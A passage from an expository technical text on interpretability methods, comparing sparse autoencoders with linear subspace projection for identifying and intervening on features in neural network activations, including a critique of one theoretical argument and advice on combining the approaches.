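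In a comparison of autoencoders that differed only in the strength of the sparsity penalty, individual entries agreed by just 15–50%, but the spaces they jointly span agreed by over 90% when the penalties were similar. Similarly, two runs of a tied linear autoencoder can find the same subspace with differently rotated columns.

One theoretical argument for the method is weaker than it looks. Dooms and colleagues prove that, in high dimensions, (wᵀx)² exceeds a threshold exponentially less often than wᵀx does, but they use the same number for both thresholds. This makes the condition much stricter for (wᵀx)², which is above 0.5 only when wᵀx is above 0.71 or below −0.71. With equivalent thresholds, such as 0.5 for (wᵀx)² and 0.71 for wᵀx, (wᵀx)² would exceed its threshold twice as often, because large negative values of wᵀx also count.

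The reconstruction results show that quadratic entries describe the activations well, but not that the network uses the shapes these entries represent. The paper leaves causal tests of this to future work.

### Where a subspace is still the right tool

Projection is still useful under superposition, but removing one feature also removes part of others. In the pentagon, removing one feature's direction also removes 10% of the squared length of each neighbouring feature and 65% of that of each of the other two. In 4,096 dimensions, random directions barely overlap, so removing one has little effect on most other features. Removing 400 dimensions removes about 10% of the squared length of a typical unrelated feature, and more from features related to the concept.

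A plain subspace works well when an experiment varies only a few things, as in the addition task, where six dimensions were enough. It also suits concepts such as weekdays, which a sparse autoencoder may spread across dozens of features. Interventions can use WWᵀ to remove or swap a component exactly, whereas replacing an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction adds an error that could itself change the output.

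A sparse autoencoder is the better starting point for cataloguing the features that a model represents across general text, because it can list more features than there are dimensions. The two methods can also be combined. Wang and colleagues initialised sparse autoencoders using the leading directions of attention outputs, which resulted in far fewer dead features. A researcher can also take a group of sparse features that seem to describe one concept, compute an orthonormal basis for their decoder directions, and test the resulting subspace by keeping, removing and swapping it.
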